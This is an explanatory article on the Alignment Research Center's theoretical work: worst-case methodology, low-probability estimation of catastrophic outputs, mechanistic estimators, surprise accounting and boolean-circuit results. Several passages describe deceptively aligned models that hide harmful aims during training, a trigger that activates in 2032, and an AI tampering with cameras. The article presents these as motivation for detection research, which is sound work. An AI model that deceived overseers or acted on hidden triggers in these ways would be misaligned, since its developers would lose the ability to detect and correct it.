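# Toy model classes as tests of relaxed worst-case alignment methods

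## Why worst-case alignment problems are relaxed and tested on small models

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Most alignment research is empirical. Researchers apply a training method or test to a current model and see how the model behaves. They learn a good deal about current models this way, but not whether the method will still work on a more capable model built differently. A smaller, more theoretical line of research aims at worst-case methods, which would work on any model a training process might produce. Nobody has found such a method yet, and the full problem is too hard to solve all at once, so theorists weaken it in specific ways and try candidate methods on systems where they can check the answer, such as boolean circuits, networks with random weights, tiny trained networks and small language models.

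Much of this work comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. ARC says it remains unsatisfied with an algorithm as long as anyone can think of a plausible way it would eventually fail.

### One counterexample is enough

Christiano (2021), in *My research methodology*, explains where this standard comes from. He calls a model "egregiously misaligned" if it strategically deceives its developers and resists their attempts to correct it. He looks for a training algorithm for which nobody can tell a plausible story of how it produces such a model. Any plausible failure story rules out an algorithm, largely regardless of how likely the story is. The algorithm must also be competitive with the unaligned method it would replace, since otherwise developers would be under pressure not to use it.

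Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe the procedure as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who looks for a case where it fails. In their running example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what the cameras will show if it carries out a plan, and humans approve or reject the plan based on the predicted video. But a plan that tampers with the cameras can look as good as one that protects the diamond. So the builder adds a "reporter", a second output that answers questions like "is the diamond still there?", and trains it on scenes simple enough for humans to be sure of the answer.

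The breaker then supposes that the prediction model uses a Bayes net (a graph of variables linked by probabilities) and that humans reason with a different one. In that case, two different reporters fit the training data perfectly. The honest reporter translates the model's variables into human ones, and would report a theft that the cameras missed. The other predicts what a human would believe after watching the video, and would report that all is well. The training score can't distinguish between them, so the builder has to try again.

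A large neural network is not a tidy Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues accept this, but they point out that a model that reasons like one is logically and physically possible, and that some of a model's reasoning might well look like this. A worst-case method has to work in that case, however unlikely it is. Toy models are useful tests for the same reason, since a method that is supposed to work on everything should also work on easy cases.

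Thinking up a single failure story is also often quicker than finding out how an algorithm behaves in practice, so a researcher can discard most ideas on paper. A method that survives a very wide range of imagined failures has a better chance of working on future AI systems whose design nobody knows yet. Christiano put the odds of finding a strategy that looks sound by this test at 25–50%. He thought a failed search would probably still turn up some "hard cases", simple situations in which misalignment seems inevitable, which he considered a useful result.

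ARC acknowledges that the approach may miss strategies that exploit structure in realistic models. The approach also relies heavily on the word "plausible", which is left undefined. A commenter on Christiano's post asked how his standard differed from ordinary paranoia, which would rule out every failure that is logically and physically possible. Christiano answered that he didn't see the two as very different and that nobody needed to draw the line firmly. He cited early cryptography as a precedent, because people there started with informal stories about how someone might learn something about a secret and gradually arrived at exact definitions.

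### Estimating how often a model would be catastrophic

ARC has since moved towards a problem that is much easier to state exactly. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, a review of its work in 2025, starts from a model M that turns an input x into an output M(x). A catastrophe detector C, which might itself consist of several AI systems, returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. Inputs come from a probability distribution D. The number to estimate is

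E[C(M(x))], for x drawn from D,

which is just the probability that the model does something catastrophic on an input from D. With a good estimate in hand, developers could train against it. They would adjust M to push the number down while an adversarial process adjusts D to push it up.

Random sampling, also called the Monte Carlo method, gets the number by running the model on randomly drawn inputs and averaging the results. It is the baseline for everything that follows. But if a catastrophe happens once in a trillion inputs, it takes about a trillion runs to see one. Ordinary adversarial training has a similar limit, because a red team has to find a bad input before anyone can train the behaviour away.

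The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) describes ways that testing can miss harmful behaviour. Users might search harder for harmful inputs than the red team did. A model might also be deceptively aligned, meaning that it has harmful aims but behaves well whenever it suspects it is in training. Hilton's *Low probability estimation* (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A trigger like that could be extremely rare in testing and then become very common. Even without such a shift, Angell, Singhal and colleagues observe in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that rare worst-case behaviours will occur once people query a model billions of times a day.

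ARC argues that an estimate would help here even if it is not very accurate. A deceptive model will presumably sometimes misjudge whether it is in training. It might do so far too rarely for a red team to notice, but still far more often than a harmless model causes a catastrophe by accident, since catastrophic actions are complicated and unlikely to happen by chance. The estimate only has to be accurate enough to distinguish these two rates. The argument also depends on the detector having some chance of recognising the catastrophe when it happens, and ARC says it does not know how to build a detector with the properties it assumes.

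### The presumption of independence

How could anyone estimate the frequency of something that has never happened? *Competing with sampling* gives a deliberately simple example. Suppose that someone inspects the detector C and finds that it returns 1 only when three separate conditions all hold. Suppose they also find, from the structure of M and D, that the three conditions are independent. If each condition holds for one input in a million, then the probability of a catastrophe is

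10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Sampling the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs, which is hopeless. Sampling each condition separately takes roughly a million runs apiece, or three million altogether. (This is a rough count. A million runs give only one expected hit per condition, so a tight estimate would need a good many more.)

The estimate is so low only because it treats the three conditions as independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher.

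In the example, the conditions are known to be independent. Usually nobody has established this, so an estimator needs a default assumption. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) take theirs from what mathematicians already do. When mathematicians know the averages of two quantities X and Y but not how the two are related, they estimate the average of XY as E[X] × E[Y], and revise the estimate if someone points out a connection.

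The main illustration is the twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. A random number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N, so treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent gives about N/(ln N)² twin primes below N. The same reasoning gives just as many pairs of primes that differ by one, which is absurd because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Once this is noticed, the estimate for x + 1 falls to almost zero. The known corrections for x + 2 together raise the estimate by only about 30%.

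The presumption gives a best guess based on the structure people have noticed so far, and new structure can completely overturn that guess. A proof has to exclude every correlation that nobody has noticed, which is why the twin prime conjecture remains unproven although the heuristic argument for it takes a few lines. The Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* likewise says that proof is too strict a standard to be feasible for neural networks.

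### Mechanistic estimators

A mechanistic estimator is an algorithm that estimates a property of a computation by reasoning from its structure. (Papers before 2025 use the term "heuristic estimator".) The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives a working rule that the estimator may never assume unseen behaviour looks like behaviour it has seen. The rule also applies to the model's internals. If two neurons are correlated on a hundred sampled inputs, a mechanistic estimator may not assume they are correlated in general.

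A mechanistic estimator can give answers that look perverse. Suppose a simple structural argument puts the average output of a function of n bits at 0, but the function returns 1 on each of the hundred inputs someone tries. Random sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would count the hundred known outputs and keep the default of 0 for the rest of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, giving 100/2ⁿ, which is practically zero for large n. If the function really does always return 1, this estimate is badly wrong, and it stays wrong until the estimator receives a structural reason for the pattern.

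Such an estimator would be useful because a deceptively aligned model is one whose behaviour on the tested inputs is misleading about its behaviour on the rest. Under this strict rule, the three-condition calculation is only partly mechanistic, since each of the one-in-a-million figures still comes from samples.

The structural reason is given as *advice*, a string π that describes structure in one particular model. ARC also calls the advice an explanation, but only the estimator uses it, and it may be as long as the model's list of parameters and just as incomprehensible to people.

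ARC wants to use explanations of this kind for two tasks. The first, already described, is low probability estimation, which means estimating how often a model produces an output too rare to appear in any feasible number of samples. The second is mechanistic anomaly detection, which means flagging inputs for which the model's output looks normal but has an abnormal internal cause.

### What makes the full problem intractable

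No efficient algorithm is likely to estimate the probability of catastrophe accurately for every model. ARC's tail-risk post notes that the general problem is at least NP-hard, and computer scientists widely believe that NP-hard problems have no efficient solution. For example, a model might act catastrophically exactly when its input satisfies some large logical formula. Its catastrophe probability is then the fraction of inputs that satisfy the formula, and even approximating that fraction is believed to be hard in general.

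Another obstacle comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from running it on inputs of their choice. If a model's weights were scrambled this way, studying its structure would be no use.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes to get around both obstacles by considering where the model came from. If somebody picked the logical formula at random, the average over all such formulas is a sensible estimate for this one. If a training process selected the formula because many inputs satisfy it, that average is a very bad estimate, but a second process running alongside training might have recorded the information used in the selection as advice. ARC presents this as its main hope. It is unproven, but it suggests which versions of the problem are worth trying first.

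It also explains why the literature distinguishes three kinds of instance. In a random instance, the parameters come from a fixed probability distribution. In a trained instance, a learning algorithm finds them. In a worst-case instance, an adversary chooses them to make estimation as hard as possible for the estimator.

### The relaxations

Toy studies make the problem easier in four main ways, often several at once:

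- Random parameters replace chosen ones. A network with independent random weights mostly has no special structure to discover, so the estimator can often do without advice.
- Formally specified inputs replace real data. The inputs are random bits or Gaussian noise, whose distribution fits on one line, whereas nobody can write down the distribution of requests to a chatbot. There is a partial way back to realistic inputs, which is to let a generative model turn noise into, say, pictures of animals, and to treat the generator and the network that classifies its pictures as one larger network. The catch is that the generator has learned from real pictures, and now it needs explaining too.
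- Somebody supplies the advice, or a theorem only claims that it exists. ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, takes this form in its main version: it asserts that suitable advice exists for every model, and leaves open how to find it.
- Average error replaces a guarantee for each model. The estimator has to be accurate on average over many randomly drawn cases, and it may be badly wrong on a few of them. For safety this is an uncomfortable concession, since a dangerous model might be one of the few.

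### Toy model classes

A toy model class is a precisely specified family of small or random computations on which researchers can test a method against a known answer. The standard example is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network that alternates matrix multiplications with a simple non-linear function applied to each neuron. If h is the list of neuron values in one layer, the next layer is φ(Wh), where W is a matrix of weights and φ is the non-linear function. φ is often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Researchers can completely specify a class of MLPs by giving the width, the depth, and Gaussian distributions for the weights and inputs. Anyone can then generate as many members of the class as they like.

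The first advantage of small models is that researchers can get ground truth. With a 20-bit circuit, a computer can try all 1,048,576 inputs. With a small network, researchers can draw so many samples that the remaining error is negligible next to the errors they want to compare. Sometimes they also narrow the question to make ground truth available. For example, the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* studies only a single output token (a word or fragment of a word) from transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

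Experiments on small models are also easy to repeat. Researchers can get a meaningful average error from a thousand random networks, but nobody can train a thousand frontier models to do the same. If the model class is defined exactly, researchers can also prove results about it, such as how an estimator's error changes as the networks grow wider.

A failure on a toy class is more informative than a success. If a method is meant to work on every model but can't handle a small random one, it needs repair, whatever frontier models turn out to be like. A success is harder to interpret because the relaxations may have removed what makes real models difficult. Christiano allows for this in his methodology. He doubts that a technique that fails on simple reasoning would work on complex reasoning, but he finds it more plausible that one could work on simple reasoning and fail on complex reasoning.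 If that happens, he plans to start with the simple cases and then move on to the harder ones.

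## How an estimator is scored: matching random sampling and counting surprise

In a toy model class, researchers can compare an estimate with the right answer, but they still have to decide how close the estimate should come and how much computation it may use. ARC takes its standard from random sampling. If a model's output has variance Var, the average of N independent runs has an expected squared error of Var/N. Reducing that error to ε² times the variance takes N = 1/ε² runs. For a model that outputs 0 or 1 about equally often, the variance is about 1/4, so 10,000 runs give a typical error of about 0.005.

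### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that a mechanistic estimator can always do this well in the same time, as long as it has suitable advice. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* starts with a simple version. Write M(θ, x) for the output of a model with parameters θ on a string x of n random bits. (The catastrophe detector counts as part of M here, so the average output can be a probability of catastrophe.) An architecture is M before anyone has chosen θ. The claim is then:

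- For every architecture M there is an estimator G, such that
- for every parameter setting θ there is a short piece of advice π, at most a constant multiple of the length of θ, such that
- for every tolerance ε > 0, G is mechanistic, takes at most about as long as 1/ε² runs of the model, and satisfies

(G(θ, π, ε) − E[M(θ, x)])² ≤ ε² × Var[M(θ, x)].

The estimator is chosen before the parameters, so nobody can tailor it to one network, and everything specific to that network has to fit into the advice. The same advice also has to work for every ε.

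ARC wants to keep the advice short so that it can learn the advice alongside the parameters without slowing training down much. It also argues that describing an object's structure shouldn't take far more space than describing the object itself.

Sampling works because random draws are usually representative. A mechanistic estimator can't rely on this, so we need another reason to expect it to match sampling. ARC gives the example of a boolean circuit with 100 input bits. A simple calculation puts its average output at 0.5, but the true average is about 0.49, and the gap is too large to be due to chance. Sampling would detect the gap after about 10,000 runs. ARC argues that such a gap must have a structural reason, which the advice can contain. For example, the circuit might use the same input in several places. In (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), treating the two brackets as independent gives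 an average of 1/16, but the correct average is 1/8 because x₂ appears in both.

Or perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit just happens to return 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Then the advice only has to record that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, and the estimator can try the combinations itself. If it has time for only 512 runs, it can try half the combinations and count each of the rest as 1/2. Its expected squared error is about 1/8,192, compared with about 1/2,048 for 512 random samples.

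That is a modest gain, a factor of four, and it explains why ARC conjectures only that an estimator can match sampling. Some computations have a core of cases with no pattern, and an estimator can't do much better than check them. ARC expects that an estimator that matches sampling everywhere would beat it by a wide margin on trained networks, because they are highly structured, but the principle doesn't guarantee this.

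### Why the conjecture needs a random context

As ARC points out, the first version is flawed because the advice can contain the answer. G can then return that number, which is fast and perfectly accurate but involves no understanding of the model.

To close the hole, ARC gives the model a second input c, called the context. The advice has to be in place before anyone draws c at random, and the estimator then has to estimate the average of M(θ, c, x) over x for that particular c. If c is 100 bits long, there are 2¹⁰⁰ different averages, far too many to list in a piece of advice the size of the network. (If c is only a few bits long, a table of answers would still fit.) The accuracy condition becomes

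average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − E[M(θ, c, x)])² ≤ ε² × average over c of Var[M(θ, c, x)],

where E and Var refer to the random x. This is the version that ARC stands behind.

The condition averages over c because requiring accuracy on every c would be too demanding. The context c could encode an entire program, which M then runs on x. The advice can't depend on c, so the estimator would have to be accurate even for the worst possible program, without advice specific to it.

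### Random and trained instances

When there is no θ, every number defining the computation comes from c. In a random MLP, for example, c is the complete set of weights. There is then nothing to give advice about, and the principle reduces to its average-case version: for any architecture and any ε, some mechanistic estimator has a squared error, averaged over random instances, no larger than that of sampling.

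All the cases ARC has solved so far are of this kind. In *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, ARC researchers say they find random instances hard enough to require new methods but often easy enough to solve. Training also starts from a randomly initialised network, so a method for trained networks has to handle that case first.

Some average-case problems are still hard. Let c encode a random program that has to halt after a million steps. Most such programs do nothing interesting, but each has positive probability, so the average error can shrink to zero only if the estimate converges to the right answer for every program. Without advice, the estimator would have to find the structure of every program. ARC describes this consequence as arguably bold.

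The main version asserts only that good advice exists, but the advice is useful only if someone can find it. For trained models, ARC therefore also has a "train and explain" version. A training algorithm T turns a random seed s (which fixes the initial weights and the order of the training data) into parameters T(s). The conjecture is that for every T there is an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into advice E(s), in time at most a constant multiple of T's. The error is now averaged over both s and c. Since E has the seed, it can follow the training run and record structure as it forms. If E takes exactly as long as T, the total computation time doubles, which ARC thinks would be well worth it to avoid a catastrophe. The main version is the special case in which both algorithms have unlimited time, so T can pick the worst possible parameters and E can pick the most helpful advice.

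The estimator does not have to verify the advice. Suppose T tries a huge number of random settings and keeps one, θ, whose average output happens to be far from what its structure would suggest. E can record that θ is a fluke, but there is no short way to show this from θ alone. ARC accepts this because the accuracy condition applies to E and G together. If the advice had to be verifiable, ARC would multiply the estimator's allowed running time by the length of θ, which it doesn't expect to be practical.

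Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) make a stronger conjecture in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They conjecture that a mechanistic procedure can match or beat any estimation procedure if it is given the training trajectory or the selection process behind the parameters. They admit that this is bold. If it is true, someone could, for example, estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning from the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of different strategies. Their algorithms have good guarantees only for networks with random weights.

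### What "mechanistic" rules out

Without the word "mechanistic", the principle would be trivially true. Random sampling with no advice already meets the time limit, and its expected squared error is exactly what the accuracy condition allows. The principle's content therefore depends entirely on a term that ARC can't formally define.

Instead of a definition, ARC has a working rule against treating observed behaviour as representative. Under this rule, when a hundred tested inputs had all returned 1, the answer was 100/2ⁿ rather than 1.

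The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives an example from number theory in which the two kinds of estimator look almost identical. The Liouville function λ(i) is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors (counting repeats) and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate its average over the whole numbers from 1 to 2³⁰, roughly a billion. A sampling estimator evaluates λ at m random numbers and divides the sum by m. A mechanistic estimator can start by presuming that λ is +1 half the time and that its values at different numbers are uncorrelated, which gives a default estimate of 0. It can then evaluate λ at the same m numbers, but it has to divide the sum by 2³⁰.

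If m is 1,000 and λ is +1 for 520 of the numbers and −1 for the other 480, the sum is 40. The sampling estimate is then 0.04, and the mechanistic one is about 0.00000004. They differ because the sampling estimator treats the thousand numbers as representative of the billion, while the mechanistic estimator corrects its default only for the numbers it has checked.

Both estimators here can choose their numbers at random. *Competing with sampling* offers "no random sampling" as a rough test of whether a method is mechanistic, but warns that the test isn't quite right. A mechanistic estimator may use randomness to choose which parts of a model to examine closely, as long as it doesn't assume that the other parts are similar.

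The rule also covers samples from objects that the estimator has built itself, such as a mechanistically calculated distribution of the neuron values in one layer. Otherwise, an estimator could build an extremely complicated object from the model and sample from that, which would reintroduce the original problem.

ARC makes an exception for data. Nobody can deduce from first principles how often people ask a chatbot for homework help, for example, so it has to be measured. ARC reasons that training has optimised the model's parameters to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has optimised the outside world that way (leaving aside deliberately poisoned data).

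Hilton says that ARC's researchers can classify most cases fairly confidently and run into very few edge cases, but that they can't yet state the test so that other people could apply it. The missing definition makes it hard for an outsider to prove or refute the general principle. When an estimator fails, ARC can also say that it lacked the right advice. ARC makes this argument about the Liouville example, saying that if the independence assumption turned out to be false, there would be an argument explaining why, and someone could supply it as advice. That may well be true, but it means that no single failure counts for much against the conjecture. *A Mike's-Eye View* concedes that ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and that continued failure to find good toy examples would be a "huge red flag".

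The problem mostly disappears when an estimator beats sampling by a clear margin. Wu and colleagues prove that, for wide random MLPs and small enough errors, one of their algorithms is faster than sampling by a factor of the network's width. Ordinary sampling can't achieve this speedup, so the theorem is informative even if no one can define "mechanistic".

### Mean squared error against compute

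In experiments, researchers score an estimator by its mean squared error at a given number of arithmetic operations. Wu and colleagues divide the squared error by the variance of a single run of the network. In these units, sampling with N runs scores exactly 1/N, so an estimator that scores one in a million is as accurate as a million samples. It beats sampling if it uses fewer operations than a million runs. They use 2³⁴ samples, about 17 billion, for ground truth, which is far more than the compute budget of any of their estimators would allow.

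They count operations because a count depends less on how well someone wrote the code. But a count can make a method look more efficient than it is. In their implementation, a small fraction of the operations takes up most of the running time. They expect that better code would fix this, and they also publish the results against clock time.

Squared error can also mislead when the quantity is a small probability p. The squared error of N samples is about p/N, while that of always guessing zero is p². Guessing zero therefore beats sampling whenever p is below 1/N, and it takes no computation. So an estimator can match sampling on a very rare event without learning anything about it. For rare events, Wu and colleagues report the error relative to the size of the probability, so a guess of zero shows up as a large error.

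A good score on one model doesn't mean much either, because an estimate can be right by luck. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks, includes a network with 432 parameters that gets 95.3% of its inputs right. Anyone who writes down "95.3%" has a perfect estimate of its accuracy without analyzing the network. The random context in the formal conjecture prevents such hardcoded answers from counting, and experiments need a similar safeguard.

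ARC's low-compute solution is to add enough random noise to the network's weights to change its accuracy significantly, and to average the squared error over many noisy copies. Someone who always answers 95.3% will then do badly. A better test, which takes more compute, is to retrain the network from different random seeds and average over the results. ARC doesn't explain why this is better, but presumably noise only damages the structure that training built, whereas retraining from a new seed builds it again.

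### Surprise accounting

Mean squared error measures how close an estimate is. It doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour remains a coincidence. For this ARC has another score, which it introduced in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

Both parts are in bits, and an event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits. The first part counts how often something in the explanation "just worked out" for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is once the explanation is in hand. (Statisticians use a similar sum, the Bayesian information criterion, to compare probabilistic models.)

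ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It looks random, but it returns TRUE on all 256 input combinations. Without an explanation, each output counts as a coin flip that came up TRUE and adds one bit of surprise, for a total of 256 bits.

The first useful fact is that the last gate is an OR, which takes one bit to specify because it could have been an AND. An OR gate returns TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, so the remaining surprise falls to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits.

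Next, the circuit has two halves of the same shape, and the NOT gates in one half follow from those in the other. Checking this for 15 pairs of wires takes 15 more bits. The pattern implies that the two inputs of the final gate are slightly anticorrelated, which raises the chance of TRUE to about 0.78. Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Checking this takes another seven bits, one for each pair of gates, and shows that the bottom half is the exact negation of the top half. The circuit therefore computes "A or not A", which is always true.

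| What the explanation includes | Estimated chance of TRUE | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR gate | 0.75 | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 0.78 | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 1 | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates improves the estimate but hardly changes the total, because the explanation takes almost as many bits to state as it saves. Squared error alone would make it look like clear progress.

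ARC knows that no better explanation exists, barring a fluke, because it built the circuit by choosing the top half at random, adding a negated copy, and joining the two with an OR gate. The copy and the final gate account for the same 23 binary choices that the explanation has to check.

In *AlgZoo*, ARC defines fully understanding a trained model as having a mechanistic estimate whose total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimization that selected the model. A process that picks one candidate out of 2ᵏ applies k bits of optimization. If an explanation needs 300 bits of coincidence and training can account for only 100 of them, the explanation must have missed some structure.

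The definition also sensibly allows a lookup table as an explanation of a network that has memorised a list of facts, provided that no other explanation has a lower total. But brute force doesn't generally count as understanding. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear in each one, so someone can check the regions of a very small network one at a time. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, however, and the total surprise of the checks soon exceeds the number of bits in the weights, which is the most information that training could have stored in them.

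Surprise and optimization are both hard to measure outside an example that ARC built itself. For the smallest network it has analysed, ARC counts about 40 bits of surprise and can say only that this plausibly matches the optimization. The count also depends on which alternatives were possible. The final OR gate adds one bit if the designer was choosing between AND and OR, but four if any of the 16 possible two-input gates could have been used. In the online discussion of *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a reply on ARC's behalf concedes that much of the accounting remains "somewhat ambiguous or informal".

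ARC now relies mainly on mean squared error against compute. It generally considers matching random sampling easier than full understanding, though still hard for most of the larger networks in AlgZoo. Hilton adds that when ARC judged explanations in bits of surprise, it was always confusing why an explanation needed to meet that particular standard, whereas an estimate of how often a model fails has an obvious use.

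## Boolean circuits and random constraint problems

A boolean circuit passes a string of bits through a fixed arrangement of gates, each of which computes a simple function, such as AND, OR or NOT, of one or two earlier bits. The task is to estimate the fraction of all possible inputs on which the last gate returns 1. Computers are built from such gates, so whatever makes circuits hard to estimate will also appear in richer systems such as neural networks.

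Suppose that z₁, z₂ and z₃ are independent random bits, and that

x₁ = z₁ AND z₂, x₂ = z₁ AND z₃, output = x₁ AND x₂.

This is the earlier example with the bits renamed. Treating the two inner AND gates as independent gives 1/16, but the true fraction is 1/8.

The estimator can repair this without trying any inputs if it keeps track of covariances as well as averages. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. Since x₁ and x₂ share only z₁, their covariance is the variance of z₁ times the averages of z₂ and z₃:

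1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/16.

Adding this to the first estimate gives 1/8, which is exactly right.

Covariances aren't always enough. Let a and b be random bits and let c be a XOR b, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Any two of these three bits are independent, so all the covariances are zero, and an estimator that tracks only pairs gives a 1/8 chance that all three are 1. But this never happens. Correcting this error requires a statistic of all three bits, and other circuits require statistics of four or five. A circuit with 1,000 gates has about half a million pairs of gates and 166 million triples. Calculating every such statistic would take longer than trying every input, so an efficient estimator has to leave most of them out.

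### Desirable properties that conflict

One way to decide how an estimator should behave is to write down the properties it ought to have and then look for an algorithm that has them all. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, did this for circuits. Let p(C) be the true fraction of inputs on which circuit C returns 1, and let G(C | Π) be the estimate when someone supplies a set Π of arguments about the circuit (ARC's later work calls these advice). Two of the properties are:

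- Linearity. If C₀ and C₁ are the circuits that result from fixing one input bit of C to 0 and to 1, then the estimate for C must be the average of the estimates for C₀ and C₁.
- Respect for proofs. Anyone who has a proof of a bound on p(C) can turn it into an argument, and the estimate must then obey the bound, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.

These two are compatible. Neyman gives an efficient algorithm that treats each argument as a linear constraint on the unknown fractions. It then uses the ellipsoid method, a standard technique for such problems, to find values that satisfy all the constraints to within a small tolerance.

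However, many different sets of numbers usually satisfy the constraints, and the algorithm returns whichever it finds. Neyman shows that taking the centre of the region of allowed numbers instead can change the estimate for a circuit without any new information about it. Given three circuits about which nothing is known, the centre correctly puts each fraction at 1/2. Adding a fourth circuit, the AND of the other three, with only the inequalities that hold for any three circuits, raises the estimate for the first circuit to 14/25.

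A third property is that the estimate should lie between 0 and 1. Neyman proves that no efficient algorithm can have all three properties unless P = PP, which hardly any computer scientist believes because it would make a huge range of counting problems easy.

The proof uses 3-CNF formulas, which are ANDs of clauses, where each clause is an OR of three variables or their negations, such as (x₁ OR NOT x₄ OR x₇). Counting the inputs that satisfy such a formula is a classic hard problem. Neyman takes a formula with k clauses and adds extra input bits, b, that determine which variables are negated. When b is random too, each clause fails with probability 1/8, independently of the others, so the enlarged formula is true on exactly (7/8)ᵏ of its inputs. The short proof of this is the first argument. Each clause can also fail in eight ways, depending on b, and each way has a trivial proof that the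 whole formula is then false, which gives 8k more arguments.

Any complete input that makes the formula false violates some clause. Respect for proofs and linearity together imply that the estimates for all inputs violating that clause in the same way average to zero. None of these estimates can be negative, so they must all be zero. For inputs that make the formula true, the estimate can be at most 1. The estimates over all inputs must average (7/8)ᵏ, the true fraction of satisfying inputs, so every satisfying input must get exactly 1. The estimator is therefore right about every input and, by linearity, about the average for any fixed choice of b. This means it can count the solutions of any 3-CNF formula using only 8k + 1 easy arguments.

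So one of the properties has to go. Neyman's algorithm gives up the third, which means that it will sometimes report a negative probability.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, add another requirement, that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no information about the digits, the natural estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 moves the estimate to 90.5, and after all twenty proofs it arrives at the true value of 78. Before the first proof comes in, what should the estimator predict for its own next estimate? It has to be 90, because if it were 91, the estimator should already have moved to 91. If Π′ is a subset of the arguments in Π, the requirement is

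G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

They call this iterated estimation, after the law of iterated expectations in probability theory. A stronger version, error orthogonality, requires the error in the estimate of Y to be uncorrelated, according to the estimator, with the estimate of any other quantity X made from the same arguments or fewer. If the two were correlated, adding some multiple of the estimate of X would improve the estimate of Y.

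Both conditions are appealing but hard to use. An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation just by recognising expressions that contain its own output and returning the required number. And because both conditions concern expressions that include the estimator's own code, they don't specify what it should return for a simple circuit. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether the new conditions rule out any estimator that already satisfies linearity and respect for proofs.

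Christiano and colleagues also tried a more concrete version, in which the errors must average zero over a known distribution of problems and be uncorrelated with a few easily computed predictors. They tested it on two problems. The first was the expected product of correlated Gaussian variables, for which they show that computing an accurate linear estimator is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a Boolean formula. The second was the permanent of a matrix. To calculate it, one takes every way of picking one entry from each row and column, multiplies the entries picked, and adds up the products. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc. A linear regression on three predictors gives an estimator with the required accuracy, but it sometimes returns a negative number for a matrix whose entries are all positive. A natural alternative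 avoids negative numbers but is not accurate enough. They conclude that the approach is unlikely to work.

In both works, the estimators that people can compute in practice sometimes give impossible answers. This is less of a problem under ARC's later standard of matching random sampling, which only requires a small squared error. For example, a probability can't be −0.001, but if the true probability is 0.001, that estimate has a small squared error.

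### The no-coincidence conjecture

Even an ideal estimator would be useless if there were no good arguments to give it. Some circuits might behave remarkably for no reason that anyone could write down. ARC thinks this doesn't happen, following the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. For example, if the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, one would expect an explanation, though not necessarily a proof.

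The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into a precise statement about reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. The circuit C has 3n input bits and 3n output bits. To draw one at random, ARC suggests n² layers of n gates, where each gate acts on three randomly assigned bits and computes one of the 8! = 40,320 possible reversible functions of them.

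The outrageous coincidence is a property P(C): no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If C behaved like a random shuffle, each of them would have a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of giving such an output, so the probability that none does is roughly

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10, about a million inputs each have a 1 in 1,024 chance of being a hit, so the expected number of hits is about a thousand, and the probability of none is around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits do have the property, such as one that flips every bit and so turns n zeros into n ones. That circuit has obvious structure, and ARC conjectures that every circuit with the property has some structure that accounts for it.

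The conjecture is that there is an efficient verifier V, which receives a circuit C and a piece of advice π and either accepts or rejects, such that

- for every C that has the property, some π of reasonable length (polynomial in the size of C) makes V accept, and
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

ARC reached this version after discarding two others. In the first, the coincidence was that a circuit with a single output bit always returns 1. But deep random circuits of the ordinary kind mostly compute a constant function, so this isn't surprising. A verifier could also do without advice by running the circuit on a few random inputs and accepting if it returned 1 each time. The second version used circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits that never output all zeros. Sampling no longer works, because the all-zero output could be too rare to find, but deep random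 circuits still mostly compute constant functions. Reversible circuits avoid this problem because they can't be constant.

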